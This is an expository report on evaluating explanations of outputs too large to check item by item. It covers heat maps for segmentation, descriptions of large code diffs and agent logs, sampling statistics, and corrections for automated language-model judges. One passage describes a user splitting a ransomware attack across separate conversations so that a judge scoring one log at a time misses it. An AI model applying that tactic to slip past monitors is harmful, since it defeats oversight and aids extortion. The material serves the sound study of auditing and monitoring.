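# Evaluating explanations when outputs are too large for humans to check item by item

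## What large outputs are, and what makes an explanation of one good

AI systems now produce large outputs, meaning outputs with too many items for a reviewer to check each one. An image model may label two million pixels in one picture, a coding agent may change hundreds of files at once, and the record of an agent's work on a research problem may run to millions of words. An item may be a pixel or region, a changed line or file, or a logged step.

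Someone who has to accept or reject such an output usually relies on an explanation of it, meaning any aid to understanding the output or its causes, such as a heat map, description, summary or report. Explanations can be wrong or incomplete, so somebody has to evaluate them too. The direct way is to give people the explanation and count the errors they find. This takes a lot of expert time, so evaluators mostly use substitutes. They compute a number from the explanation (a proxy metric), check only a sample of items, or use a language model as an automated judge.

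### Three running cases

A segmentation map assigns a class, such as road or tumour, to every pixel of an image. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used collection of street scenes with 19 classes for evaluation. *Cars Can't Fly up in the Sky* (2020) gives the image size as 2048 by 1024 pixels, so one map holds 2,097,152 labels. Checking them at one second per label would take 24 days of continuous work. The Cityscapes annotators drew polygons around objects instead of working pixel by pixel, but labelling and checking one image still took more than an hour and a half on average. Even then, the right label was not always clear. When two annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% excluding those that either had marked as unclear.

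The usual explanation of a segmentation map is a heat map, a second image whose brightness shows how strongly each part of the input influenced the result. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Image Segmentation in Medicine, Industry, and Beyond* (Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova, 2024) describes the common method. The network gives every pixel a raw score for every class. A heat map can explain a single pixel's score, but covering one class in one image would take thousands of heat maps. So most methods add up the scores for one class over all the pixels of interest, S = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ, and compute how S responds to changes in each input pixel. One heat map then stands for many decisions, even though two halves of a region could have received the same label for different reasons.

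The second case is a diff, a list of all the lines that a code change adds and removes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The agents translated 1,448 files, and the diff that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines. The code-hosting site GitHub displays at most 300 files and 20,000 lines of a diff (GitHub, *Repository limits*), and 20,000 lines is about 2% of those additions. The explanation of a diff is normally a commit message of a few lines or a longer prose description of what changed. To review the rewrite, Sumner ran a test suite of over a million assertions, checked what AI reviewers caught, and did a good deal of reading by hand. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed.

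The third case is an agent log, the record of an AI agent's instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) uses a log of about 13 million tokens (word fragments), which would take one person very roughly 650 hours to read. Its explanation is a timeline on which language models have labelled each stretch of activity, with every label linked back to the log.

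### What the output contains, and why the system produced it

An explanation can describe what an output contains or give the reasons for it. About 93% of the developers surveyed for *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (2022) thought a commit message should both summarise what changed and describe why the change was necessary.

The two need different evidence. A reader can check the claim "this change removes the retry logic from the upload module" by opening the file. For the claim "the agent removed it because a test kept failing", the log may show a failing test shortly before the deletion, but that order of events doesn't establish the cause. Heat maps address only why a model assigned a label, and give no direct information about whether the label is correct. Gipiškis and colleagues cite a network that detected sky mainly because of the trees nearby. Every sky pixel in such an image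 could be labelled correctly, and the heat map would still show a dependence on trees that might cause errors in a scene without them.

Claims about reasons are harder to check because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and that the conclusions vary across tasks and models.

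### Faithful, plausible, useful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Explanations of large outputs are often about the output's contents, so this report uses faithfulness to cover both whether an explanation is true of the output and whether it is true of the process that produced it.

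An explanation's usefulness to a reviewer is distinct from both properties. Auditing success measures this usefulness by how often a person using the explanation finds real errors and accepts what is correct in a given time.

An explanation can be useful and still be entirely unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust correct outputs more often and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

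Judged by auditing success, the fake heat map works, but only as long as its appearance happens to track the correctness of the output, and the user has no way of noticing when that stops. A faithful explanation arguably gives a better reason to expect success to carry over to new outputs, but faithfulness doesn't guarantee success. The 13-million-token log is a perfectly faithful account of its own contents, but it is useless for reviewing them. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, give a milder example in which a person might judge the explanation of a misleading claim both plausible and faithful, and still share the claim on social media.

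Plausibility without faithfulness is dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that asking people to rate explanations can measure only plausibility, because people who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. This argument is strong for claims about the model's reasons, but much weaker for claims about the output's contents, which a rater with access to the output can verify.

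### False claims and omissions

An explanation of contents can fail by making a false claim or by omitting something important. These errors require different searches, and financial auditors have long designed their procedures accordingly. The accountancy body ACCA teaches auditors to check that recorded sales really happened by tracing ledger entries back to customer orders, and to check for missing sales by tracing orders forward to the ledger. The American standard on audit sampling, the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, likewise states that auditors cannot detect omitted items by sampling recorded ones and must sample from a source that includes them, such as shipping documents.

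An explanation is like the ledger, and the output is like the orders. To catch false claims in the description of a diff, a reviewer goes through its sentences and opens the files they mention. To catch omissions, the reviewer has to go through the changed files and check whether the description covers each one. A description might have a dozen sentences, while Bun had 1,448 files. The first check takes longer as the explanation grows, and the second takes longer as the output grows, so omissions are hard to catch when the output is large.

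This asymmetry appears in research on summaries of medical records. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) observes that the accepted remedy for invented claims is a link to the source note, and that omissions have no equivalent remedy. Existing methods for finding omissions start from the source. *OmitEHR* (2026) judges whether sentences in a patient's record are salient, meaning that they belong in the summary, and whether the summary covers them. It takes the K most salient sentences and shows a reviewer the ones missing from the summary. A larger K catches more omissions but gives the reviewer more to read. The method bases salience on summaries that clinicians wrote in the past, and a new kind of agent log may have no comparable archive.

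*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tests whether a summary includes a particular fact from its source, but somebody still has to pick the fact. The test replaces that fact in the source with a plausible alternative and checks whether a language model then assigns the same summary a lower probability. If the probability doesn't change, the summary probably left the fact out. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best version scored 0.825, against 0.640 for the best method that only compared texts. However, rewording the text without changing its meaning substantially weakened the signal.

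Some false claims are like omissions because they don't point to a particular part of the output that a reader could check. If a description of the Bun change had said "no change in behaviour", a reader would have had to search the whole diff to refute it. Sumner reports one regression caused by a line that looks nearly identical in Zig and Rust. Code inside Zig's `assert` always runs, but code inside Rust's `debug_assert!` is left out of the released version, and this in certain cases broke a feature that reloads edited files.

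### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of explanations by how closely each evaluation resembles real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. "Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" gives the example of a display for correcting segmentations of microscope images, which researchers would test by having users correct segmentations of the target images. The paper counts "better identification of errors" as one possible result, which is close to auditing success. It adds that a proper baseline is how well explanations written by humans help other humans with the same task.

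Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants, but it gives them a simplified task and often replaces experts with lay people. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or predict a model's output from the input and the explanation. Choosing between explanations takes little effort, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument it may measure little beyond plausibility.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal definition of quality as a proxy instead of testing explanations with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once human experiments have validated the proxy, and they list matching proxies to real applications as an open problem.

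Proxy metrics belong to this last level. So do automated judges, since no person takes part when the judge gives its score, although developers often check judges against human ratings, which adds some support from the level above. Sampling is harder to classify. An expert who inspects 200 randomly chosen items is a real person doing a real task, but the result is an estimate of the number of errors. It becomes evidence about an explanation only if some experts inspect the items with the explanation and others inspect them without it.

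### Measures of agreement and error

Nearly all studies of these substitutes report their results in a few standard measures, which one set of invented counts can define. Suppose an automated judge checks a diff of 300 files and flags some as faulty, and an expert then reads every file.

| | Expert finds a fault | Expert finds no fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the file | 24 | 12 | 36 |
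| Judge passes the file | 36 | 228 | 264 |
| Total | 60 | 240 | 300 |

- Precision is the share of flagged files that are really faulty: 24/36 = 0.67.
- Recall is the share of faulty files that the judge flagged: 24/60 = 0.40.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.50. It is low whenever either of them is low.
- Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far two sets of numbers rise and fall together. With yes and no coded as 1 and 0, it is (24 × 228 − 12 × 36) / √(36 × 264 × 60 × 240) = 0.43.
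- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two raters, corrected for chance. Judge and expert agree on 252 of 300 files, or 0.84. Two raters who flagged 12% and 20% of files at random would agree on 0.12 × 0.20 + 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.728. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the judge covers: (0.84 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728) = 0.41.

The correction matters because errors are usually rare. A judge that passed every file would find no faults and have a kappa of zero, but it would still agree with the expert 80% of the time. The judge in the table agrees 84% of the time but misses 36 of the 60 faults.

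Precision and recall apply to summaries as well. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) measures both by counting concrete details. Precision is the share of details in the summary that also appear in a complete reference, so false claims lower it. Recall is the share of the reference's details that the summary includes, so omissions lower it. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compared written summaries of how software agents behave with experts' observations of the same agents, and found a mean precision of 0.819. For example, no expert's observations matched the point that an agent frequently checks for walls in its path.

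If a human reviewer replaces the judge, the same table measures auditing success. This reviewer would have found 40% of the faults and accepted 95% of the sound files (228 of 240), and a full report would add the time taken. Accepting a faulty file is a more serious mistake than rejecting a sound one. For accounts as a whole, the PCAOB treats incorrect rejection as a matter of efficiency because further checking ordinarily corrects it, whereas incorrect acceptance leaves the misstatement in place.

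Correlation has a second use, which matters most for judging a substitute. Evaluators can give comparable groups of reviewers different explanations of the same outputs, then compare each group's auditing success with the score that the proxy metric, the sample or the automated judge gave its explanation. High scores on the substitute are useful only if reviewers find more errors with the explanations that score higher.

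## What a random sample can and cannot establish

A reviewer who can't check every item can check a random sample. The arithmetic is the same whether they sample an explanation's sentences to look for false claims or the output's items to look for omissions, and most of it comes from older fields such as veterinary medicine and satellite mapping. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide for makers of satellite maps, notes that random selection makes such a check valid without any assumptions about the model. The check therefore works even when nobody understands the system that produced the output.

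### The chance of seeing a fault

Suppose a fraction p of the items are faulty and a reviewer checks n items at random. Each check lands on a sound item with probability 1 − p, and all n do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

About 1.7% of pull requests (proposed code changes) have inconsistent descriptions. At that rate, a random sample of 20 has a 29% chance of including at least one. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 175 checks, or about three hours of work at a minute per check. If the fault rate were 1 in 10,000, it would take about 30,000 checks, or 500 hours.

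A random sample is much more likely to reveal one fault than to find them all. Sumner's rewrite of Bun had 19 known regressions in 1,448 translated files. If each regression was in a different file, a reviewer who opened 200 files at random would have had a 94% chance of opening at least one affected file, but on average would have opened only two or three of the 19.

The formula also holds only if reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they notice only 40% of them, the effective rate falls from 1.7% to 0.68%, and the number of checks needed rises from 175 to about 440.

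If the reviewer finds no faults in n checks, we can estimate an upper limit on the fault rate p by setting the chance of n clean checks, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% and solving for p. For small p this gives roughly p = 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. No faults in 300 checks means a fault rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. In a two-million-pixel street scene, 1% is still about 20,000 pixels, easily enough to contain a pedestrian.

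The more familiar formula for a margin of error, 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n), fails when the sample contains no faults. It gives a margin of zero, as if 300 clean checks had proved the output perfect. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against with fewer than a few hundred data points.

Estimating a fault rate takes far more checks than finding one fault. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the example of a cattle disease with an expected prevalence of 15%. A vet has to test 545 animals to estimate the prevalence to within 3 percentage points, a fifth of the expected value. Estimating a fault rate of 1.7% with the same relative precision takes about 5,550 checks. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that the sample size needed for reliable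 and precise intervals ranged from tens to thousands, depending on the task and the metric.

### Neighbouring items are not independent checks

This reasoning assumes that each check adds new information, but pixels from the same image mostly don't. If a network mistakes a bus for a truck, it mislabels thousands of adjacent pixels at once. Similarly, an agent that misreads its instructions at step 10 may spend the next fifty steps acting on that mistake, so a reviewer who checks all fifty may learn little more than from checking one.

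Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect. If a reviewer takes m items from each cluster (an image, say, or a log), the design effect is

D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. It is 0 when two items from the same image are no more alike than items from different images, and 1 when all the items in an image are right or wrong together. Dividing the number of checks by D gives the number of independent checks they are worth.

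Suppose ρ is 0.3 and reviewers check 1,000 pixels in each of 50 images. D is then 300.7, and the 50,000 labels are worth about 166 independent ones. Checking only ten pixels per image would give the equivalent of 135 independent labels, and checking every pixel would give 167, because the equivalent number can't exceed the number of images divided by ρ. Checking ten pixels in each of 500 images would give about 1,350, so extra effort should go into more images rather than more pixels per image.

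Stevenson gives typical values of ρ between 0 and 0.05 for non-communicable diseases and calls values above 0.4 uncommon, but there is no reason to expect similar values for pixels or log steps. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of clustering in question sets for language models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so by my arithmetic the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10%. Reviewers therefore have to estimate the clustering from their own data.

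Clustering also raises the upper limit given by the rule of three. If the 300 clean checks were 30 pixels from each of ten images, with ρ at 0.3, they would be equivalent to about 31 independent checks, and the upper limit on the fault rate would be roughly 10% instead of 1%.

### Random, stratified and suspicion-led samples

In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance of selection. For a stratified sample, the reviewer divides the items into groups, such as road pixels and pedestrian pixels, and draws at random within each. Stevenson notes that stratifying gives a more precise estimate when items within a group are alike and the groups differ. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* describes stratified random sampling as a widely recommended general-purpose design.

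Many people who read agent logs look where trouble seems likely instead of sampling at random. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, suggests reading runs that hit errors or token limits and runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, which may have used an unintended shortcut. It also suggests oversampling rare but important categories, such as mental health crises in chatbot conversations.

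An invented example shows what each choice achieves. A change has 10,000 items, 200 of them faulty. An explanation leads the reviewer to suspect 1,000 items, including 120 of the faulty ones. The other 80 are scattered through the remaining 9,000. The reviewer has time to check 400 items.

| Suspected items checked | Other items checked | Faults found on average | 95% margin on the overall fault rate |
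|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample of 400 | | 8 | ± 1.4 points |
| 40 | 360 | 8 | ± 1.3 points |
| 111 | 289 | 16 | ± 1.1 points |
| 300 | 100 | 37 | ± 1.7 points |
| 400 | 0 | 48 | no estimate |

Checking only the items the explanation points to finds six times as many faults as random checking, but 12% of those checks find a fault, while the true rate is 2%. To estimate the rate for the whole change, the reviewer needs to know each item's chance of selection and weight the item by the inverse of that chance. In the fourth row, each suspected item checked represents 3.3 items and each other item checked represents 90. If the reviewer finds 36 faults among the suspected items and one among the others, the estimate is 36 × 3.3 + 1 × 90 = 210 faults, or 2.1%. In the last row, the other items have no chance of selection, so weighting can't correct the estimate. Weighting also can't correct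 an estimate from items chosen on a hunch, because their chances of selection are unknown.

The allocation that best estimates the rate (the third row) finds fewer than half as many faults as the allocation in the fourth row, so a reviewer has to decide whether to aim at fixing this output or measuring how bad it is.

In the example, the explanation points to 120 of the 200 faults, so its recall is 60%. Recall is close to what auditing success requires, but estimating it requires sampling the 9,000 items that the explanation does not point to. Finding one fault in 100 checks there is compatible with about 2 to about 490 faults in the 9,000, so the explanation's recall could be as high as 98% or as low as 20%. Dubois and colleagues likewise say that when an automated scanner reports only the logs it flags, reviewers must also read a sample of the rest. I suspect that people skip this step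 more than any other because it is dull and usually turns up nothing.

### Correcting an automated judge for its errors

An automated judge can read all 10,000 items, but its raw flag rate is a poor estimate of the fault rate because false alarms raise it, misses lower it, and the two seldom cancel out. A small human-labelled sample can correct for these errors.

One method needs two properties of the judge: its recall, which statisticians call sensitivity, and its specificity, the share of sound items that it passes. If θ is the true fault rate, then

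flag rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The Rogan–Gladen correction, from epidemiology, estimates a true rate from the results of an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language-model judges. Suppose a judge flags 10% of items, and it correctly flags 80% of faulty items (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of sound ones (its specificity). The true rate of faulty items is then (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 6.7%. In a set of 10,000, about 667 items are faulty, and the judge flags 533 of them along with 467 of the 9,333 sound ones, so nearly half its flags are false alarms.

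When faults are rare, the estimated fault rate depends heavily on the specificity. The same flag rate would imply a fault rate of 9.1% if specificity were 0.97, but 2.8% if it were 0.92. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a real judge, GPT-5.4, which sorted 65,704 pairs of comments by reviewers of scientific papers into similar and not similar. In a labelled set of 164 pairs, the judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate from 1% to 9%. The study's intervals include this uncertainty, and it resampled whole papers to allow for clustering.

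The divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is zero for a judge that guesses, and the smaller it is, the more it magnifies errors in the inputs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting it before trusting any corrected figure. Fiedler also tested measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. On biology questions, the divisor for one judge was 0.38 with answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 with answers from Gemma 3. Comparisons that reused error rates this way could favour the worse model with high statistical confidence. The same problem presumably applies to comparing two explanation methods if the judge finds errors more easily in one style of writing than in the other.

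Since people have to label a sample anyway, the correction is only worth using if it beats their labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when it does, assuming that the judge can read an unlimited number of items. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, their condition requires both to exceed about 85% when half the items are faulty, about 94.5% when 7% are faulty, and about 99% when 1% are faulty. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, met the condition. One judge met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

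### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a different correction, which does without sensitivity and specificity. It starts from the judge's average over the large unlabelled set and subtracts the judge's average error on the small labelled one. The method generalises what survey statisticians call the difference estimator. Its 95% margin is

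1.96 × √(variance of (judge − human) / n + variance of judge / N)

for n labelled and N unlabelled items.

Suppose a judge flags 10% of 10,000 agent logs as faulty. People label another 400 logs, drawn at random from the same stream. On those 400, the judge wrongly flags 16 logs and misses 4 faulty ones. It overstates the fault rate in that sample by (16 − 4) / 400, or 3 points, so the corrected estimate for the stream is 10% − 3% = 7%. The judge's errors have a variance of 20/400 − 0.03² = 0.0491, and its flags have a variance of 0.09. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.0491/400 + 0.09/10,000), or about 2.25 points.

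If the judge also flags 10% of the labelled logs, people have found 28 of those 400 logs faulty, which is again 7%. The human labels alone give a margin of error of 2.5 points, and adding the ten thousand machine verdicts narrows it by a quarter of a point.

The gain is small because the judge's errors (5% of the logs) are nearly as common as the faults (7%). With human labels alone, the uncertainty depends on how much the faults vary from log to log (a variance of 0.065), whereas with the correction it depends on how much the judge's errors vary (0.049). If half the logs were faulty and the judge still made 20 errors in 400, evenly split between false alarms and misses, the correction would reduce the margin of error from 4.9 percentage points to 2.4.

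The value of satellite maps also depends on their quality. In *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (2024), using a map of maize fields with an accuracy of 0.96 was as good as having nearly six times as much ground data, while using one with an accuracy of 0.73 was as good as having only 1.2 times as much. Without the correction, even a map with an accuracy above 0.85 underestimated the maize area by 40%.

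Plain prediction-powered inference takes the judge's verdicts at full weight, and with a poor judge the result can be worse than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ, chosen from the data. The estimate becomes the human average plus λ times the difference between the judge's averages on the unlabelled and the labelled logs. At λ = 0 the judge counts for nothing, and λ = 1 is the original method. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for all these methods, and applying them to the 400 logs gives:

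| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | Worth how many human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 7% | ± 2.50 points | 400 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 7% | ± 2.70 points | about 340 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 7% | ± 2.25 points | about 490 |
| PPI++, with λ = 0.57 | 7% | ± 1.84 points | about 740 |

Chen and colleagues prove that the second method always has a larger variance than the third in large samples, and that no method can do better than the fourth for yes-or-no labels under their assumptions. In this example, the sensitivity and specificity correction does worse than ignoring the judge.

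The older correction has one advantage, which Lee and colleagues stress. It still works when the fault rate differs between the labelled set and the rest, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. Suppose the people labelling logs had sought out faulty ones until these made up half of the 400. With the same judge, prediction-powered inference would estimate a fault rate of 15%, about twice the truth, while the older correction would still give 7%. This matters in practice because Dubois and colleagues recommend stratified validation sets, with extra examples of rare categories. Such a set is a sensible way to study a judge's mistakes, but if it is then used for prediction-powered inference, it has to be weighted to correct for how its examples were selected. Dubois and colleagues say it is still an open question how large the set should be.

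### What more checking cannot repair

Some faults exist only across several items. One file in a diff may write dates with the day first while another reads them with the month first, and each file is correct by itself. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, describes a harder case, in which a user splits a ransomware attack across separate conversations. In one, the user asks for a script that encrypts files and saves the key, and in another, for a web page that demands a bitcoin payment for the key. Each request could pass for ordinary work. In the paper's largest test sets, six logs from a split attack were hidden among about 600. When the attacks involved biology, a judge that scored one log at a time was almost useless at picking out the six.

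Random sampling does even worse on faults that show up only when several logs are compared. A sample of 60 logs out of 600 has a 10% chance of including any given log, but only a 1% chance of including both members of a given pair. If the fault is spread across six logs, the chance of including all six is less than one in a million. A reviewer who did draw all six would still have to read them side by side and notice the connection. Correcting the judge with human labels doesn't help if the labellers also saw one log at a time, because they would have passed the same logs as the judge.

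The other limit is the human labels. Lee and colleagues assume that human judgment is correct, and the other corrections rest on the same assumption. If reviewers miss 60% of faults and raise no false alarms, a true fault rate of 5% looks like 2%, and a larger sample only narrows the interval around 2%. Both corrections then adjust the judge's results towards the reviewers' mistakes, because they count a fault that the judge catches and the reviewer misses as a false alarm.

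Errors in the reference labels are a practical problem for segmentation maps. The two Cityscapes annotators disagreed on 4% of pixels, and at least one of them must have been wrong on each of those. If a model's measured error rate is 3%, much of that might come from wrong reference labels. *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2023) had two or more people label each point without seeing the map's label, and kept only the points on which they all agreed. This removes many wrong labels, but not those where everyone makes the same mistake. It also removes ambiguous points, where a map is probably most likely to be wrong, so the measured accuracy may be too high.

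## Computed metrics for explanations of segmentation maps

People can check the labels in a segmentation map by sampling pixels, because a person can name a pixel's class. A heat map has no such human labels, so researchers experiment on the network instead. They alter the image where the heat map is bright, run the network again and compute how much its output changed. Most of these proxy metrics come from image classification, and segmentation complicates nearly all of them.

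### Which pixels the map explains

A classifier gives an image one label, so its heat map explains the score for that label. For a segmentation network, somebody has to choose what the heat map should explain: a single pixel, one cyclist or every car in the street. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, express the choice as a request mask R, which is 1 for the pixels of interest and 0 everywhere else. Dividing the usual sum of class scores by the size of the mask gives the average score to explain:

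S = Σ Rᵢ fᵢ / Σ Rᵢ

where fᵢ is the score for that class at pixel i.

Opposite effects within the mask can cancel out. Suppose brightening one input pixel raises the rider score by 2 in the upper half of a cyclist and lowers it by 2 in the lower half. The average doesn't change, so a heat map of the average leaves that pixel dark even though both halves depend on it. Smaller regions avoid this but give the reviewer more maps to read. In one Cityscapes image, a network labelled a cyclist's legs correctly as rider but the upper body as person. Hoyer and colleagues made a map for each part, and the bicycle stood out in the map for the legs but not in the map for the upper body.

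### From a score to a heat map

Seg-Grad-CAM, one of the best-known gradient-based methods for segmentation, measures how S responds to small changes in an inner layer of the network rather than in the input pixels. Such a layer holds coarse images, called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern in the input. The method computes how strongly S responds to each feature map, sums the maps using those responses as weights, and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph.

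Someone has to choose the layer, but *MiSuRe Is All You Need to Explain Your Image Segmentation* (Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean, 2024) argues that no layer in a segmentation network is a good choice. In a U-Net, a common design, the narrow middle layer contains a summary of the whole image but isn't the only layer that determines the output, while the last layer determines the output but lacks that summary.

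Masking methods hide parts of the image and measure the effect. A segmentation version of RISE hides random parts many times, compares each new segmentation with the original one, and averages the masks with the most weight on those that preserved the result. With 2,000 masks, this took Hasany and colleagues 52 seconds per image, against 0.07 seconds for Seg-Grad-CAM. Grid saliency, the method of Hoyer and colleagues, searches for a good mask directly. It looks for the mask M that minimises

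λ × (area of M) + (average loss of score inside R)

when only the pixels in M stay visible. A larger λ gives a smaller map and tolerates a larger loss.

### Deletion and insertion

In the deletion test, an evaluator removes pixels in order of their brightness on the heat map, brightest first, and records the score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should drop early. Suppose the rider score starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 as the evaluator removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. The area under this curve, where lower is better, is 0.29, compared with 0.48 for a straight-line fall between the same endpoints.

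For insertion, the evaluator instead starts from an empty image and first restores the pixels that are brightest in the map, so a higher area is better. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) used steps of 5% and also reported the area for the first 30% of the steps, which tests the brightest parts of the map. For segmentation, the evaluator can track S, or the similarity between the new segmentation and the original one.

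The deletion and insertion tests can legitimately disagree about the same map. If the network can recognise a rider from either a helmet or handlebars, removing only the helmet changes little, but restoring only the helmet brings the label back. A map that highlights only the helmet will therefore do badly on deletion and well on insertion.

### Overlap with annotated regions

Overlap metrics compare the area a heat map highlights with an outline that a person drew around the object. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one of them. It requires no further runs of the network, but it treats the outline as the correct explanation. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025) points out that heat maps often highlight only part of an object, while the outline covers all of it. Gipiškis and colleagues ask whether a good map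 for segmentation should cover the whole object or only its boundary, and whether the most important pixels might lie outside the object.

Highlighting a large area can also inflate overlap scores. *SL-CBM* (2026) therefore divides the intersection by the highlighted area alone. For an object of 100 pixels, a map that highlights 400 pixels, including the whole object, has an IoU of 0.25, and a map that highlights 10 pixels inside the object has an IoU of 0.10. Under the revised formula, the large map still scores 0.25, but the small one scores the maximum of 1, as would a map that highlights a single pixel inside the object.

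Overlap scores have a more basic problem in segmentation, where the network has already outlined the object. A heat map that copied this outline would score as well as the segmentation itself but give the reviewer no new information. A faithful heat map of a network that recognises riders by their bicycles would score badly, because it would highlight the bicycle, which is outside the rider's outline.

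### The preserved image and its size

Another group of tests keeps only the highlighted pixels and measures how much of the original result remains. These tests favour maps that highlight a lot. Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless method, highlights almost the entire image, so removing the rest changes almost nothing. According to *SL-CBM*, two common metrics of this kind, average drop and average increase, fail to detect Fake-CAM.

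Hasany and colleagues therefore report two numbers, adapting an earlier proposal by Mullan and Sonka. The first, Dice explained, compares the segmentation of the preserved image with the original segmentation:

Dice = 2 × (pixels in both) / (pixels in one + pixels in the other)

If the network originally labelled 1,000 pixels as liver and now labels 900, with 855 pixels in both sets, Dice is 1,710/1,900, or 0.90. The second number, the perturbation ratio, is the number of pixels kept divided by the number in the segmented object. Mullan and Sonka had instead divided by the number of pixels in the whole image. A good map has a high Dice score and a low ratio.

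MiSuRe (minimally sufficient region) starts by keeping only the pixels of the predicted object. It enlarges this area until Dice exceeds 0.9, then prunes as many pixels as it can while trying to preserve the segmentation. Hasany and colleagues compared it with Seg-Grad-CAM and RISE on 400 samples from abdominal CT scans and 181 from everyday photographs. The thresholds in the table set how bright a pixel had to be to stay in the image.

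| Method | CT scans: Dice | CT scans: pixels kept / object size | Photographs: Dice | Photographs: pixels kept / object size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seg-Grad-CAM, threshold 0.05 | 0.431 | 254 | 0.693 | 5.5 |
| RISE, threshold 0.2 | 0.935 | 319 | 0.883 | 9.2 |
| RISE, threshold 0.4 | 0.656 | 121 | 0.639 | 3.0 |
| MiSuRe | 0.797 | 11.4 | 0.810 | 0.22 |

RISE at the lower threshold has the best Dice scores because it keeps so much of the image. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, the size of the masks here, a ratio of 319 for an organ of 100 pixels would mean keeping 64% of the image. Raising the threshold lowers RISE's Dice score by more than a quarter in both columns, so a comparison at one threshold is weak evidence about the method.

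MiSuRe has the best balance, but its search directly optimises Dice and area, which are nearly the same quantities the evaluation measures. The ratio of 0.22 also needs caution. Taken at face value, it means the network could segment an object from about a fifth as many pixels as the object contains, mostly along its edges. With a coarser mask of 56 by 56 cells, the ratio on the same photographs was 1.97 and Dice was 0.77. Part of the difference is probably because a finer mask can follow an edge more closely. But Hoyer and colleagues deliberately keep their masks coarse, because a search over fine masks can find adversarial artefacts, which are patterns that produce the desired output but that a person wouldn't recognise as evidence.

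### Off-target leakage

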